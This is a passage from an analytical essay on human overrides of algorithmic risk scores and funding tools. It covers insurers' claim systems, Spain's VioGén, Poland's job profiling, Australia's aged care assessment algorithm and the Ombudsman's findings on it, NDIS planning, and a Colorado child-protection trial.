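The court wrote that whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions is an argument about the merits that the parties can address later, so the order is not a finding against the company. The most recent ruling, recorded in the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) for 1 September, is also procedural. It let the company amend its answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The court had not certified the case as a class action when UnitedHealth Group filed the new answer three days after that ruling.

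### PxDx and the 1.2-second review

The dispute over Cigna, another large US insurer, is mainly about how much time doctors spend reviewing denials. Its PxDx system checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna covers the test or procedure, but does not produce a risk score. Mismatches go to a doctor, who can sign the denials in batches.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023, from internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. Spending two minutes on each request would have taken 10,000 hours, or roughly 30 doctors working full time for the two months.

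Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests, that it matches codes without using artificial intelligence, and that it doesn't deny anyone care, because the review takes place after treatment. The last point is fair, but the patient may still have to pay the bill. Cigna's reply also doesn't explain what the doctor contributes. She has nothing to judge if the codes alone settle the claim, and 1.2 seconds is too short for her to find out what is missing if they don't.

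The 1.2-second figure comes from journalists' reading of company documents, and no court has confirmed it. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, patients suing Cigna allege a similar pace of about one denial a second. A federal court in California let part of their case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, go ahead in 2025. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the ruling doesn't establish how long the doctors took.

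If the reported time is accurate, the doctors' override rate would be almost useless for judging the system. A doctor who doesn't open the file can't find a reason to disagree, so she would approve nearly every denial whether the system was good or bad.

### VioGén and the officer who can only raise the risk

Recorded override rates exist for two public systems in Europe. Spain's police have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. An officer fills in a questionnaire about the case, and the software returns a risk level, which determines how much protection the police give the woman. An external audit published by the Eticas Foundation in 2022 reported that officers kept the software's risk level in 95 per cent of cases.

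Officers could raise the level but not lower it, so the software set a binding minimum. The 95 per cent must include some women whose risk the officer thought the software had overstated, but the figure can't show how many. It also can't show how often officers adjusted an answer on the questionnaire to get the level they wanted.

The rate does show that officers seldom used the power they had. That could be because the software rarely understated the danger, or because a higher level means more patrols and checks for a station already short of staff. The New York Times reported in 2024 on a government review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. The software had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

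Finding that most of the women killed had low ratings isn't enough to prove that officers should have overridden the software far more often. Suppose that 90,000 women have low ratings and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed, while 10,000 have higher ratings and seven times that chance. Nine women die in the first group and seven in the second. More than half of the deaths are among women with low ratings, even though the software has sorted the women rather well. An officer would need to know which nine of the 90,000 to worry about. It would be more useful to compare women whose ratings officers raised with women who had similar answers but whose ratings officers left unchanged.

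Spain introduced a new version, VioGén 2, in January 2025 and reportedly removed "negligible", the lowest of the five risk levels, so that every woman with an active case is rated at low risk or higher. Some women whom an officer previously had to move up from "negligible" should now start at "low" automatically, so fewer overrides under VioGén 2 would not necessarily mean that officers had become more deferential. The 95 per cent figure describes only the old version.

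### Poland's 58 overrides in 10,000

The profiling system that Poland's employment offices used until 2019 had a much lower override rate. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that counsellors changed the profile in 0.58 per cent of cases. The system sorted job seekers into three groups, and those in the third could get very little help.

In this case it is hard to believe that staff simply agreed with the software. The system sorted people by their answers to a short set of questions on topics such as skills, health and willingness to work. Two experienced counsellors sorting the same people independently would probably disagree far more often than once in 170 cases. There was also no later event, such as a new assault, that could prove a profile right.

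Panoptykon's explanations match the pressures in Nora's example. Counsellors lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors, and some believed the computer was more objective than they were. The local managers who forbade overrides restricted counsellors more than any target would, because they took away in practice a power that the rules had granted.

Even so, the 0.58 per cent figure covers only open disagreement. Counsellors entered the answers themselves, so they could enter different answers to get a different profile without an override, as some social workers do with their forms.

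### What if the score is usually right?

A low override rate can mean that a score is rarely wrong, as agencies and insurers can argue, or that staff miss most of its mistakes. Practitioners would override 3 per cent of scores if the tool were right 97 times in 100 and they caught every mistake, but also if it were right 70 times in 100 and they caught one mistake in ten.

The data that would most directly separate the two explanations are the judgments practitioners record before they see the score, and their decisions in cases where researchers later find that the score was wrong, as happened in Allegheny County.

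An agency could also test whether extra work or penalties discourage staff from overriding scores. In a randomly chosen half of its offices, it might require written reasons for agreement as well as for overrides, or stop counting overrides against targets. The scores would be equally accurate in both groups of offices. If overrides rose from 3 to 12 per cent, the extra nine percentage points would be disagreements that staff had previously kept to themselves, though some of them might be mistaken. If the rate stayed at 3 per cent, it would be much more plausible that staff rarely override the scores because they agree with them.

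When Nora must be 91 per cent sure before overriding the score, she overrides only in obvious cases, and more than nine in ten of her overrides should turn out right. If overriding were no more burdensome for her than agreeing, she would also act on closer calls and be wrong more often. A very high success rate could therefore mean that staff are suppressing many sound but less certain objections, though an agency may take it as a sign that its workers are excellent. To tell which, the agency would have to look at the cases in which staff came close to overriding and didn't.

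A close match between nH Predict's predictions and actual stays would prove little by itself. A model that doesn't systematically overestimate or underestimate stays could come within 1 per cent of the total over many thousands of patients, without any pressure on staff. But if payment stops on the predicted day and the patient can't afford to remain, the stay ends that day, and the prediction looks accurate because the insurer acted on it. A fair test would compare predicted and actual stays for patients whose insurer never saw the prediction. It would then check whether patients who left on the predicted day were more likely to go back to hospital.

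## What happens when the score cannot be overridden, only sent back?

Australia has gone further than the agencies and insurers that discourage overrides. Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set how much public money an older person gets for help at home, and the assessor cannot change the result. An assessor or family who thinks it is wrong can only ask for a review.

### How the Integrated Assessment Tool sets a funding level

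The programme, Support at Home, pays for services such as cleaning, meals and personal care so that people can stay out of nursing homes. It has eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. A person placed one level too low loses between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, depending on the level.

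An assessor interviews the older person and enters the findings in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire that includes 11 validated clinical tests. An assessment can take three hours for someone with complex needs. Assessors do about 24 per cent of assessments by phone. An algorithm turns the answers into a funding level, and an official called the assessment delegate formally makes the decision. A second algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait for the money.

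The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom of information law, describe three layers in the funding algorithm. The first covers what the person can do for herself, and the second covers how well her needs are already met. The third covers "compounding factors", which make her case more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help.

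In an invented example, Edith is 84 and has Parkinson's disease, and her husband lifts her out of bed each morning. Her assessor, Maria, learns that he is waiting for a heart operation and types this into a notes field. The note can shape Edith's support plan, which lists the services she might buy. But the algorithm doesn't use the notes, so his operation can't affect her funding unless one of the set questions also captures it.

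Edith's family couldn't have checked the calculation either. An official wrote in October 2025 that the legal rules specify the first two layers but not the third, which consists of regression equations. These multiply each answer by a weight and add up the results. Without the weights, the family couldn't work out why Edith got level 4 and not level 5, even with a copy of every answer.

### From "accept or adjust" to "must be accepted"

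The tool was not binding at first. Assessors could override it in a small 2022 trial in which actors played older people. HelloCare (2025) reports that a workforce guide from May 2025 still let assessors accept or adjust the result and encouraged them to consider the older person's goals.

By then the government had apparently already decided to remove the override. Officials told a Senate hearing in 2026 that it had made that decision in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic. The guide may have been accurate for the older programmes that Support at Home replaced, but assessors had very little notice of the change. The department's talking points show that its staff planned to phone the assessment organisations on the eve of the launch, the day the new manual came out, to tell them they must accept the result for ongoing home support.

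Assessors could still use the override for a few other recommendations, such as end-of-life care, short-term restorative care and a place in a nursing home, but not to move someone from level 3 to level 4. The department's prepared answers also ruled out overrides for First Nations people but advised assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests. The prepared answer on hardship and other extenuating circumstances just described the three layers again.

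The department gave a legal reason. Under section 78 of the Aged Care Act, delegates must classify people by the criteria in the rules, and the department read section 81-10 of those rules as not allowing any level other than the algorithm's. Officials were still working through the consequences shortly before the launch, and on 19 October one wrote that some draft instructions "still run into the authority issue". Much of the surrounding correspondence is blacked out, so it is unclear how they resolved this.

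The override button apparently still worked. If assessors used it to change a home support level, the software would prompt them for a reason, and the department planned to monitor such cases and raise them with the assessor's organisation as part of managing its contract. The Australian software thus allowed a change that the law, on the department's reading, no longer permitted, whereas in the Polish employment offices some managers forbade what the rules allowed.

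At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for if she could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, an official in the department, answered that the delegate checks how the assessor has filled in the tool. She said the human decision is "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that it accurately represents the person. The delegate therefore vouches for the answers but not for the funding level, which is what Edith has to live on. The department has also blamed assessors when the tool gets a result wrong, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*.

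### The department's reasons and its evidence

Greg Pugh, who heads the department's home support division, told the Senate that under the old system people with similar needs got very different funding depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors approved about 20 to 25 per cent of packages at the highest level, but in some places they approved as many as 60 per cent. He also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

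The first argument is stronger. Unspent money is weak evidence that assessments are generous, because people may also be unable to spend their funding when no provider can send a carer.

Consistent levels could still be wrong, and the department's evidence that they are right is weaker. It prepared an answer for assessors who asked how it knew the algorithm would produce the correct outcome. The answer was that the algorithm draws on more than 22,000 assessments, that assessors use their judgment when they fill in the form, and that the department would monitor the results.

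The department collected those 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial that began in April 2023. It then hired the consultants Taylor Fry to review the data, and their opinion was narrower than the department's answer suggests. They mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would operate alongside funding assessments without determining funding directly. They called it prudent to run such a system for a period before funding depends on it. They wrote that their review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker.

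Despite the large total, the depression test and the two incontinence tests were each taken by fewer than 3 per cent of participants, or at most about 660 people. The consultants thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for taking them. Assessors also rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to.

The more basic objection in Hindustan Times' article is that experts used the assessment answers to estimate how much support a person would need, and there is no public evidence that anyone compared those estimates with later outcomes. Ideally, the developers would have recorded what care people at each level of need received and whether they did well on it. A larger sample would not solve this problem, since 200,000 assessments scored in the same way would only reproduce the experts' opinions more precisely.

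### What 800 requests for review can show

An older person who disagrees with her level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. By the time of the Senate hearing, the department had registered about 800 requests to review assessment organisations' decisions. It had finished 181 of these reviews and changed the decision in 24, or 13 per cent.

This covers only the people who asked for a review, so, like UnitedHealth's successful appeals, it does not give an error rate. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, so if the pace was similar afterwards, probably no more than one or two people in a hundred asked for a review. They often asked without knowing how the tool had reached its result. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, a support service, reported a 50 per cent rise in requests for information and advocacy.

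The 157 decisions that stood are also hard to interpret. On the department's reading of the rules, a reviewer has no more freedom than the delegate did. She can find that Maria ticked the wrong box, but if every box is ticked correctly, she must confirm the level even if she thinks it far too low. So a low rate of changed decisions may mean that the tool is usually right, or only that assessors usually fill it in correctly.

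The officials could not tell the Senate how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's outcome. That count would have been more useful than the number of requests for review, because delegates see every case, not only those where someone complains.

### Reopening an assessment

From 29 June 2026, the department let delegates return an assessment form to the assessor, who would amend it and run the algorithm again. The delegate would see both the original result and the new one. Until then, Maria could not edit the form once she had finalised it, even if she noticed a mistake before the delegate had decided. Delegates could request a correction, but only after the decision and within 42 days. The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes the change, drawing on training materials.

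How much this helps Edith depends on why her level is too low. If Maria recorded that Edith can shower alone when she can't, correcting the answer may raise her from level 4 to level 5. If the problem is her husband's operation, and no set question covers it, Maria has nothing to amend. And if every answer is right but the equations give too little weight to the combination of Parkinson's and falls at night, rerunning them will produce level 4 again.

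Kathy Eagar, a professor and one of the tool's most prominent critics, called the function "a potential workaround" that creates extra work and spares the department from admitting a problem. That seems a fair description of the second and third cases, but it understates the function's value in the first, because assessors make mistakes in long interviews and before June could not fix them in time.

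The function may also tempt people to work backwards from the result they want, as some social workers do with their forms. A delegate who thinks Edith belongs at level 6 can return the form, and Maria can look for answers she could justify scoring as worse. Edith would get the money she needs, but the department would learn nothing about where its equations fail.

An experiment could show how many wrong levels come from wrong answers. Two assessors would separately assess the same random sample of people, and a panel of clinicians would set a level for each person without seeing either result. If the assessors often disagreed, editing and better training would help. If they gave the same answers but the panel's level differed from the algorithm's, either the algorithm or the panel would be wrong.

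### The bill and the minister's promise

Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, introduced the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026 to restore the override by law. The Senate passed the bill shortly before its winter break, and only the governing Labor party opposed it. The Nationals' *Coalition puts the care back into aged care* presents the Senate vote as a message to the government from "Parliament". To become law, the bill also has to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, and assessors still had no override months later.

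The vote did change the government's position. Egan's *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (2026) reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised his own form of human intervention, to be worked out over the winter. Under the plan as it stood in July, delegates would refer complex cases to the department when the result did not reflect the person's needs (CareVision, *Government Plans Human Review Pathway for Complex Aged Care Assessments*, 2026).

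The bill would have let someone close to the assessment change Edith's level on the day. Under the minister's plan, the delegate can only pass the case to an official who has never met her, and Edith waits for the answer. But a small central team is easier for the department to keep consistent than hundreds of delegates, and its decisions would form a record of where the tool fails.

### The Ombudsman's report

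The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry into the tool in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed the inquiry in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his findings on 26 October. He concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and made ten recommendations.

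The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the law, the department's supervision and what the department had told the public. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) makes clear that he did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or establish how often people got a wrong one. Orange City Life reports him as saying that many of the outcomes were inappropriate. He may well believe this from the complaints he received, but his investigation did not measure it.

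He confirmed that assessors have no legal authority to replace the result, and wrote that the department had not understood important parts of its own legal framework and might still not understand them. He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that wrongly calculated people's welfare debts. One was to explain automated decisions plainly, give people a way to seek review, and publish the underlying rules and algorithms. The other was to set up a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

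The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, nearly a year after the launch and less than three weeks before the report. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result. He was also unpersuaded by the department's trials and consultations, because they dealt with earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

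UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, and had not enforced the quality controls in its contracts with assessment organisations. This finding weakens the department's main defence, because Pugh had told the Senate that the tool is only as strong as the information entered into it. If human judgment can enter only through the assessors' answers, the department had even more reason to check their qualifications.

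Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports that the department also made too little use of complaints to detect faults. Hotline workers in Allegheny County could correct a score they distrusted, although nobody collected their corrections for two and a half years. Australian assessors couldn't correct the level, so complaints were one of the few ways the department could learn that something was wrong.

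Anderson recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, without committing to act on it, and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases, which Anderson doubted would be enough. The government now describes that process as being for exceptional circumstances and expects it to open in January 2027.

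His doubt seems justified unless the government also changes the rules. If the law allows only the algorithm's level, neither a delegate nor a department official can lawfully choose another one. Section 78 leaves the criteria to the rules, so the government might be able to add an exception to them without a new Act. Without an exception, the new route could become a slower way of checking the answers. The government has also announced an independent review of both algorithms, with a report due in the first half of 2027.

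### The Senate's interim report and the cost of an override

A Senate committee reached much the same view in November 2026. Its interim report made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms during assessments, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Senators outside the government argued that the tools often underestimate need. Labor's senators declined to comment on the recommendations until the final report, and the committee extended its inquiry for another year.

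The dispute is partly about money. More than 390,000 people had ongoing packages at the end of June 2026. If overrides raised one in ten packages by a single level, they would cost between A$200 million and A$780 million more a year. A government with a limited budget has reason to fear overrides, because clinicians would use them mainly to raise levels. Few will argue that the person they are assessing should get less.

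However, the budget may not have been what limited care. Rebekha Sharkie, a crossbench member of parliament, told the House that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, and the minister said this was because providers could not expand fast enough. If he is right, a higher level might have given some people a larger budget that they couldn't spend.

A higher level of help would not shorten the wait either. Over 106,000 people were waiting for the level that the government had already approved for them. One family told the Ombudsman that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. To help her, a clinician would have to override both the algorithm that sets priority and the one that sets funding.

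### Disability plans and the power to substitute

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for more than half a million Australians with disabilities, has been moving in the same direction, though it started with a more flexible system. In 2023, software generated a "typical support package" from a person's age, disability and level of function, according to iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"*. Staff could change the package if it did not meet the person's needs, and an agency delegate had to sign it, so it was a recommendation in the sense used for the hotline.

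The government of the day had planned a stricter system, in which contractors would assess people with a standard tool, match each person to one of 400 "personas" and assign a budget accordingly. It dropped the plan in July 2021 after disability groups objected that 400 types could not capture their members' needs. Bill Shorten, who had attacked the plan as "RoboPlanning" while in opposition, kept automation when he became the minister but promised not to remove the human element.

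Parliament amended the National Disability Insurance Scheme Act in 2024 to allow a new kind of plan, in which a set method turns an assessment of needs into a budget. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* calls this a move towards computer-guided planning. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that staff would have no discretion to amend the budgets the new system produced. The National Disability Insurance Agency, which runs the scheme, has promised that real people will approve every plan.

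Both statements can be true, since a person can approve a plan she has no power to change, as aged care delegates do with funding levels. The agency's assurance would address the critics' concern only if the person approving a plan could also reject it and decide what happens next.

The Guardian also reported a change to appeals, under which the tribunal could no longer set a person's support itself and could only send the plan back for another assessment. Tribunals that review federal decisions in Australia can ordinarily do either.

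Tom, a hypothetical man with a spinal injury, has a plan that pays for 20 hours of support a week. His occupational therapist persuades the tribunal that he needs 30. If the tribunal can substitute its own decision, it writes 30 into the plan, and the agency has to pay. If it can only send the case back, the agency assesses Tom again, and unless the new assessor answers the questions differently, the tool produces 20 hours again. He can then return to the tribunal, which still believes he needs 30 but can only send the case back again. If each round takes eight months and has a one in four chance of getting him more hours, he would wait 32 months on average.

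One argument for remittal is that it keeps everyone under the same method. A tribunal sees one case at a time and doesn't have to keep within a budget, so if it sets hours itself, people who appeal may get more than people with the same needs who don't. A tribunal can also attach orders when it sends a case back, and these can be effective if they settle an answer that the tool uses as input. An order to treat Tom as needing help to turn over at night would change the calculation, but an order to reconsider whether 20 hours is enough might not.

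The power to substitute a decision does not always help much either. A tribunal normally has the same powers as the official whose decision it reviews. Under the older NDIS plans, that official judged which supports were reasonable and necessary, so the tribunal could make the same judgment afresh. An aged care delegate makes no such judgment about the funding level. Even if a tribunal could substitute its own decision for hers, it would have to choose the level that the algorithm produces from the right answers, provided the department has read the rules correctly.

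### When does a remade decision come out differently?

People often get a better result when a court sends a decision back to human officials. Creyke and McMillan (2004), in *Judicial Review Outcomes*, followed up Australian cases in which a court had set aside a federal agency's decision. About 60 per cent of the applicants eventually got a favourable outcome when the agency decided again. Schuck and Elliott (1990), in *To the Chevron Station*, found that challengers won major changes in about 40 per cent of the cases that American federal appeals courts had returned to agencies.

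These figures show that an agency told to decide again won't necessarily reach the same decision with better reasons. Review may not have caused every favourable outcome, since a person's circumstances or the agency's policy may have changed during the years in court. People who sue an agency and win also probably have stronger cases than most.

More importantly, neither study is about decisions that a formula fixes. An official who learns from a court that she ignored a medical report can read it and change her mind. The court's reasons have no effect on an algorithm unless someone changes an answer, a weight or the code. Whether sending a case back can help therefore depends on what went wrong the first time:

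| What went wrong | Run the tool again with corrected answers | Review by someone who must apply the same rules | Review by someone free to set the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer on the form | Can fix it | Can fix it | Can fix it |
| Important fact that the form doesn't ask about | No change | No change | Can fix it |
| Right answers, badly weighted by the rules | No change | No change | Can fix it |
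| Software that departs from the rules | No change | Can fix it, if someone checks the software | Can fix it |

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to set the hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Until then, nurses had used their own judgment. *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (Lecher, 2018) describes the case of Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Lawyers suing on behalf of patients discovered that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which had affected the hours of hundreds of people.

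Even a careful reassessment by a nurse would not have helped Dobbs with that fault, because the software would have mishandled the same diagnosis again. The lawyers found the error by questioning the people responsible for the system, which a patient appealing alone can't do. Yet the state court stopped the scheme in 2018 because officials had not given the public proper notice of the new rule, not because the hours were wrong.

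A remittal also achieves nothing if the agency won't check what its own system has done. In the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), Anderson describes a man he calls Mr D, who held a bridging visa while he waited for a decision on his application for a protection visa in Australia. No risk score was involved, but the case shows how an automated process can undo a successful appeal.

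The Department of Home Affairs refused Mr D's application, and he appealed. One division of the tribunal set the refusal aside and sent the case back to the department. Three months later, a second division, which was dealing with his family's applications, noted that it had no jurisdiction over his case because the first had already decided it. Departmental records included "no jurisdiction" but not the reason. The computer system treated the entry as meaning that he had never made a valid appeal, and automatically cancelled his bridging visa in October 2023.

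So Mr D lost his visa because of a record of the appeal he had won. His lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision and asked for a new visa. The department told him to apply again, then rejected the application, wrongly saying that he had no undecided visa case. It rejected a second application because nobody had revoked the cancellation. The cancellation still stood only because the department had not checked the documents it already held. When he complained, the department told him that it could not review a decision once it was made and that he should stop complaining. It granted his third application.

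By then, his employer had suspended him, and the family had lost its only income for more than two months. Anderson found that the department had acted unlawfully and unreasonably. The department accepted all six of his recommendations, including an apology and a review of whether it had enough safeguards for automated decisions.

The original mistake was a few missing words, and any official who opened the tribunal's decision could have spotted it in minutes. Unlike the aged care delegates, Home Affairs staff could correct the outcome themselves, by revoking the cancellation, but for two months they assumed the computer was right. If the tribunal had been able to grant the visa itself, the department would have had less to decide, but Mr D would still have depended on someone to enter the result correctly.

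## Would a binding score decide better than an advised practitioner?

Critics of Australia's aged care algorithm want assessors to regain the power to override it because it can set the wrong funding level. But assessors with that power can also replace a right level with a wrong one. Which arrangement gives better decisions depends on how often each kind of mistake happens and how much harm it does.

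### The case for a binding score

A binding score gives two families with the same records the same decision, whoever answers the phone. It also prevents selective adherence, in which practitioners follow the score for some people but not for others. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a bail tool in Kentucky increased racial disparities in release because judges ignored its recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Binding recommendations would have prevented that, though not any bias in the tool itself.

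Even fair-minded practitioners disagree, and psychologists call this unwanted variation "noise". Suppose Ruth would investigate 50 of 100 families and Daniel only 30 of the same 100. For at least 20 families, the decision depends on whether Ruth or Daniel takes the call. A formula has no such variation, although it can make the same mistake every time.

Research on prediction also favours formulas. In clinical prediction, a practitioner weighs the facts in her head, while in statistical prediction a formula combines them by fixed rules. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared the two in a 1954 book, and Grove and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2000. Statistical prediction usually matched or beat clinical prediction. One likely reason is that developers can use recorded outcomes to set a formula's weights, whereas a hotline worker seldom finds out what happened to the families she judged.

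Practitioners may also use less of what they know than they think. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes research by Dhami and Ayton in which simple decision trees with a few cues accurately modelled UK judges' bail decisions. If a judge is in effect applying a simple rule unevenly, a court might decide better by consistently applying a tested one.

A binding score could bring large gains. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, cite a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm chose who stayed in jail before trial. The simulation suggested that crime could fall by up to 24 per cent with no more people in jail.

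However, much of this evidence compares a formula with a practitioner who works without one. An agency deciding whether to allow overrides needs to compare the formula with a practitioner who has already seen its score.

### What a practitioner can add

Practitioners often know things the score leaves out, such as the arrival of the hungry boy's grandmother. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* gives errors in the data and unusual facts about a case as reasons for allowing overrides.

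Practitioners may also have aims that the score was not built for. A child protection worker has to decide whether an investigation would do any good, and the chance that the child will later be removed from home doesn't settle that if a colleague visited the family last month. A judge may think that a 19-year-old deserves a lighter sentence than a man of 40, even if the younger man is more likely to reoffend.

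A practitioner can be right to reject an accurate score. But the information she has beyond the score can also mislead her, and she may describe a mistake about risk as a difference in aims.

### How overrides can help or harm

Suppose a score gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. Reviewers look at every case, correct 40 of the 100 mistakes, and wrongly reverse 30 of the 900 correct decisions. That leaves 60 of the original mistakes and adds 30 new ones, for a total of 90. The reviewers' 70 overrides have reduced the number of mistakes by ten.

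If they wrongly reverse 45 decisions instead of 30, the total rises to 105 mistakes, and the agency would have done better by following the score alone. They still catch 40 per cent of the score's mistakes and leave 95 per cent of its right decisions alone. When there are only two possible decisions, overrides reduce mistakes only if more than half of the overrides are right.

| | Score's mistakes | Corrected | Wrongly reversed | Mistakes left |
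|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviewers | 100 | 40 | 30 | 90 |
| Slightly less careful reviewers | 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| Original reviewers with a better score | 50 | 20 | 32 | 62 |
| 70 overrides at random | 100 | 7 | 63 | 156 |

The original reviewers do far better than chance, since random overrides would correct only seven mistakes, but they barely improve on the score. If the developers halve the score's error rate, the same reviewers will make decisions worse overall, because they will have fewer mistakes to correct and more correct decisions to overturn. An agency that improves its tool may therefore need to reconsider its override rules, even if its staff are as skilled as before.

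Many people would still accept the five extra mistakes if each of the 40 corrections protected a child from serious injury and each of the 45 wrong reversals led only to a needless visit.

### The Colorado trial

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a risk score in one of Colorado's largest counties. The trial covered 4,681 children whose families were reported to child protection between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which families to investigate, and chose about 30 per cent.

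The trial randomly assigned households to two groups. Teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 for households in one group but not the other. Like Allegheny County's current score, it predicted removal from home. Families who were reported again stayed in their original group. The teams did not have to consult the score, and no score automatically triggered an investigation. They recorded the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

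Grimon and Mills measured harm from hospital records across the state. Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer admissions for injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. The researchers also combined six kinds of hospital visit, including injuries, emergencies, exposure to drugs and confirmed maltreatment, into a harm index, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores. The index was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children whom the county placed in foster care than for the others, a gap about nine times as large.

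This evidence is encouraging but not overwhelming. The index result has a p-value of 0.046, so a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in 22 if the score had no effect. Grimon and Mills chose the six outcomes before the trial but did not commit in advance to a way of combining them. The fall in injury admissions, which they highlight in their abstract, has a p-value of 0.068, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. However, all six outcomes moved in the same direction, and several other ways of combining them gave similar results.

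The largest effect was among the children who suffered most. The share of children in the worst 1 per cent on the index fell from 1.5 per cent without the score to about 0.6 per cent with it, or roughly 20 fewer children. The researchers had not planned this test in advance either. They detected no change in new reports or removals, though the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals. The trial is also part of a research programme led by two of the people who built the Allegheny tool, which is another reason to want a replication.

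The teams investigated about as many families as before, but they chose different families at each level of the score. A high score made an investigation hardly any more likely in either group, so the teams did not get these results by following the score mechanically. Investigators found injuries on 11 per cent of the children they visited in the group with scores, compared with 6 per cent in the other group. The children whom the teams decided not to investigate also had a slightly lower harm index afterwards when the score was available.

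Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' notes. Teams that had the score were more likely to mention siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. The score summarised the family's history but did not use the new allegation, which a team member read aloud before anyone looked up the score. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing the history together, so they could think harder about the allegation. This fits their finding that nearly all of the benefit was in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

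A high score was also a poor guide to whether a visit would help. The county had already investigated 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children within the previous year.

### Would a stricter rule have done better in Colorado?

The trial randomised access to the score, not whether it was binding. Teams in both groups could decide as they liked, so the trial shows that an advisory score was probably better than no score, but it doesn't directly show how either would compare with a binding one. State law prevented a group in which the score alone decided, because it requires an investigation of some allegations and rules one out for others, whatever the score.

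Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the score had decided alone. They took the families whose teams had no score, ranked them by the score they would have had, and assumed that the county investigated the top 30 per cent. Where the score and the team would have made the same decision, the hospital records already show the result. For the other families, the researchers had to make assumptions:

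- If the team investigated and the score would not have, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation.
- If the score would have investigated and the team did not, they tried a range of values for how much an investigation would have helped.

The first assumption favors the score. Suppose a team investigates a family, the mother gets help, and her son stops turning up in hospital with injuries. The estimate assumes that he would have done just as well if the score had ruled out an investigation.

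Even with this advantage, the score alone did slightly worse than the teams that could see it, unless investigations are implausibly effective. But the difference is "statistically indistinguishable" from zero, so the abstract's claim that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation is too strong. Because the estimate favoured the score, the lack of a clear difference still counts somewhat against making the score binding. The fairness results are clearer. Following the score alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the unaided teams did.

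The second estimate concerns a mandatory threshold, under which the county would have to investigate the highest-scoring families as well as those the teams chose. This could help only if the teams were leaving high-scoring children in danger. Among children who scored 20 and were not investigated, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams couldn't see the score, and 0.1 above when they could. Showing teams the score had therefore already achieved most of what a mandatory threshold might have, and Grimon and Mills found no significant expected gain from adding one.

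This estimate is based on few children, and the fall from 0.6 to 0.1 has a p-value of 0.070. It also can't be applied directly to Allegheny County, where the default for high scores changed decisions much more than the score itself did. A better test would use reports that the law leaves to the county's discretion, and randomly assign high-scoring families to teams that must investigate or teams that are free to decide.

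### Judges who override bail and sentencing scores

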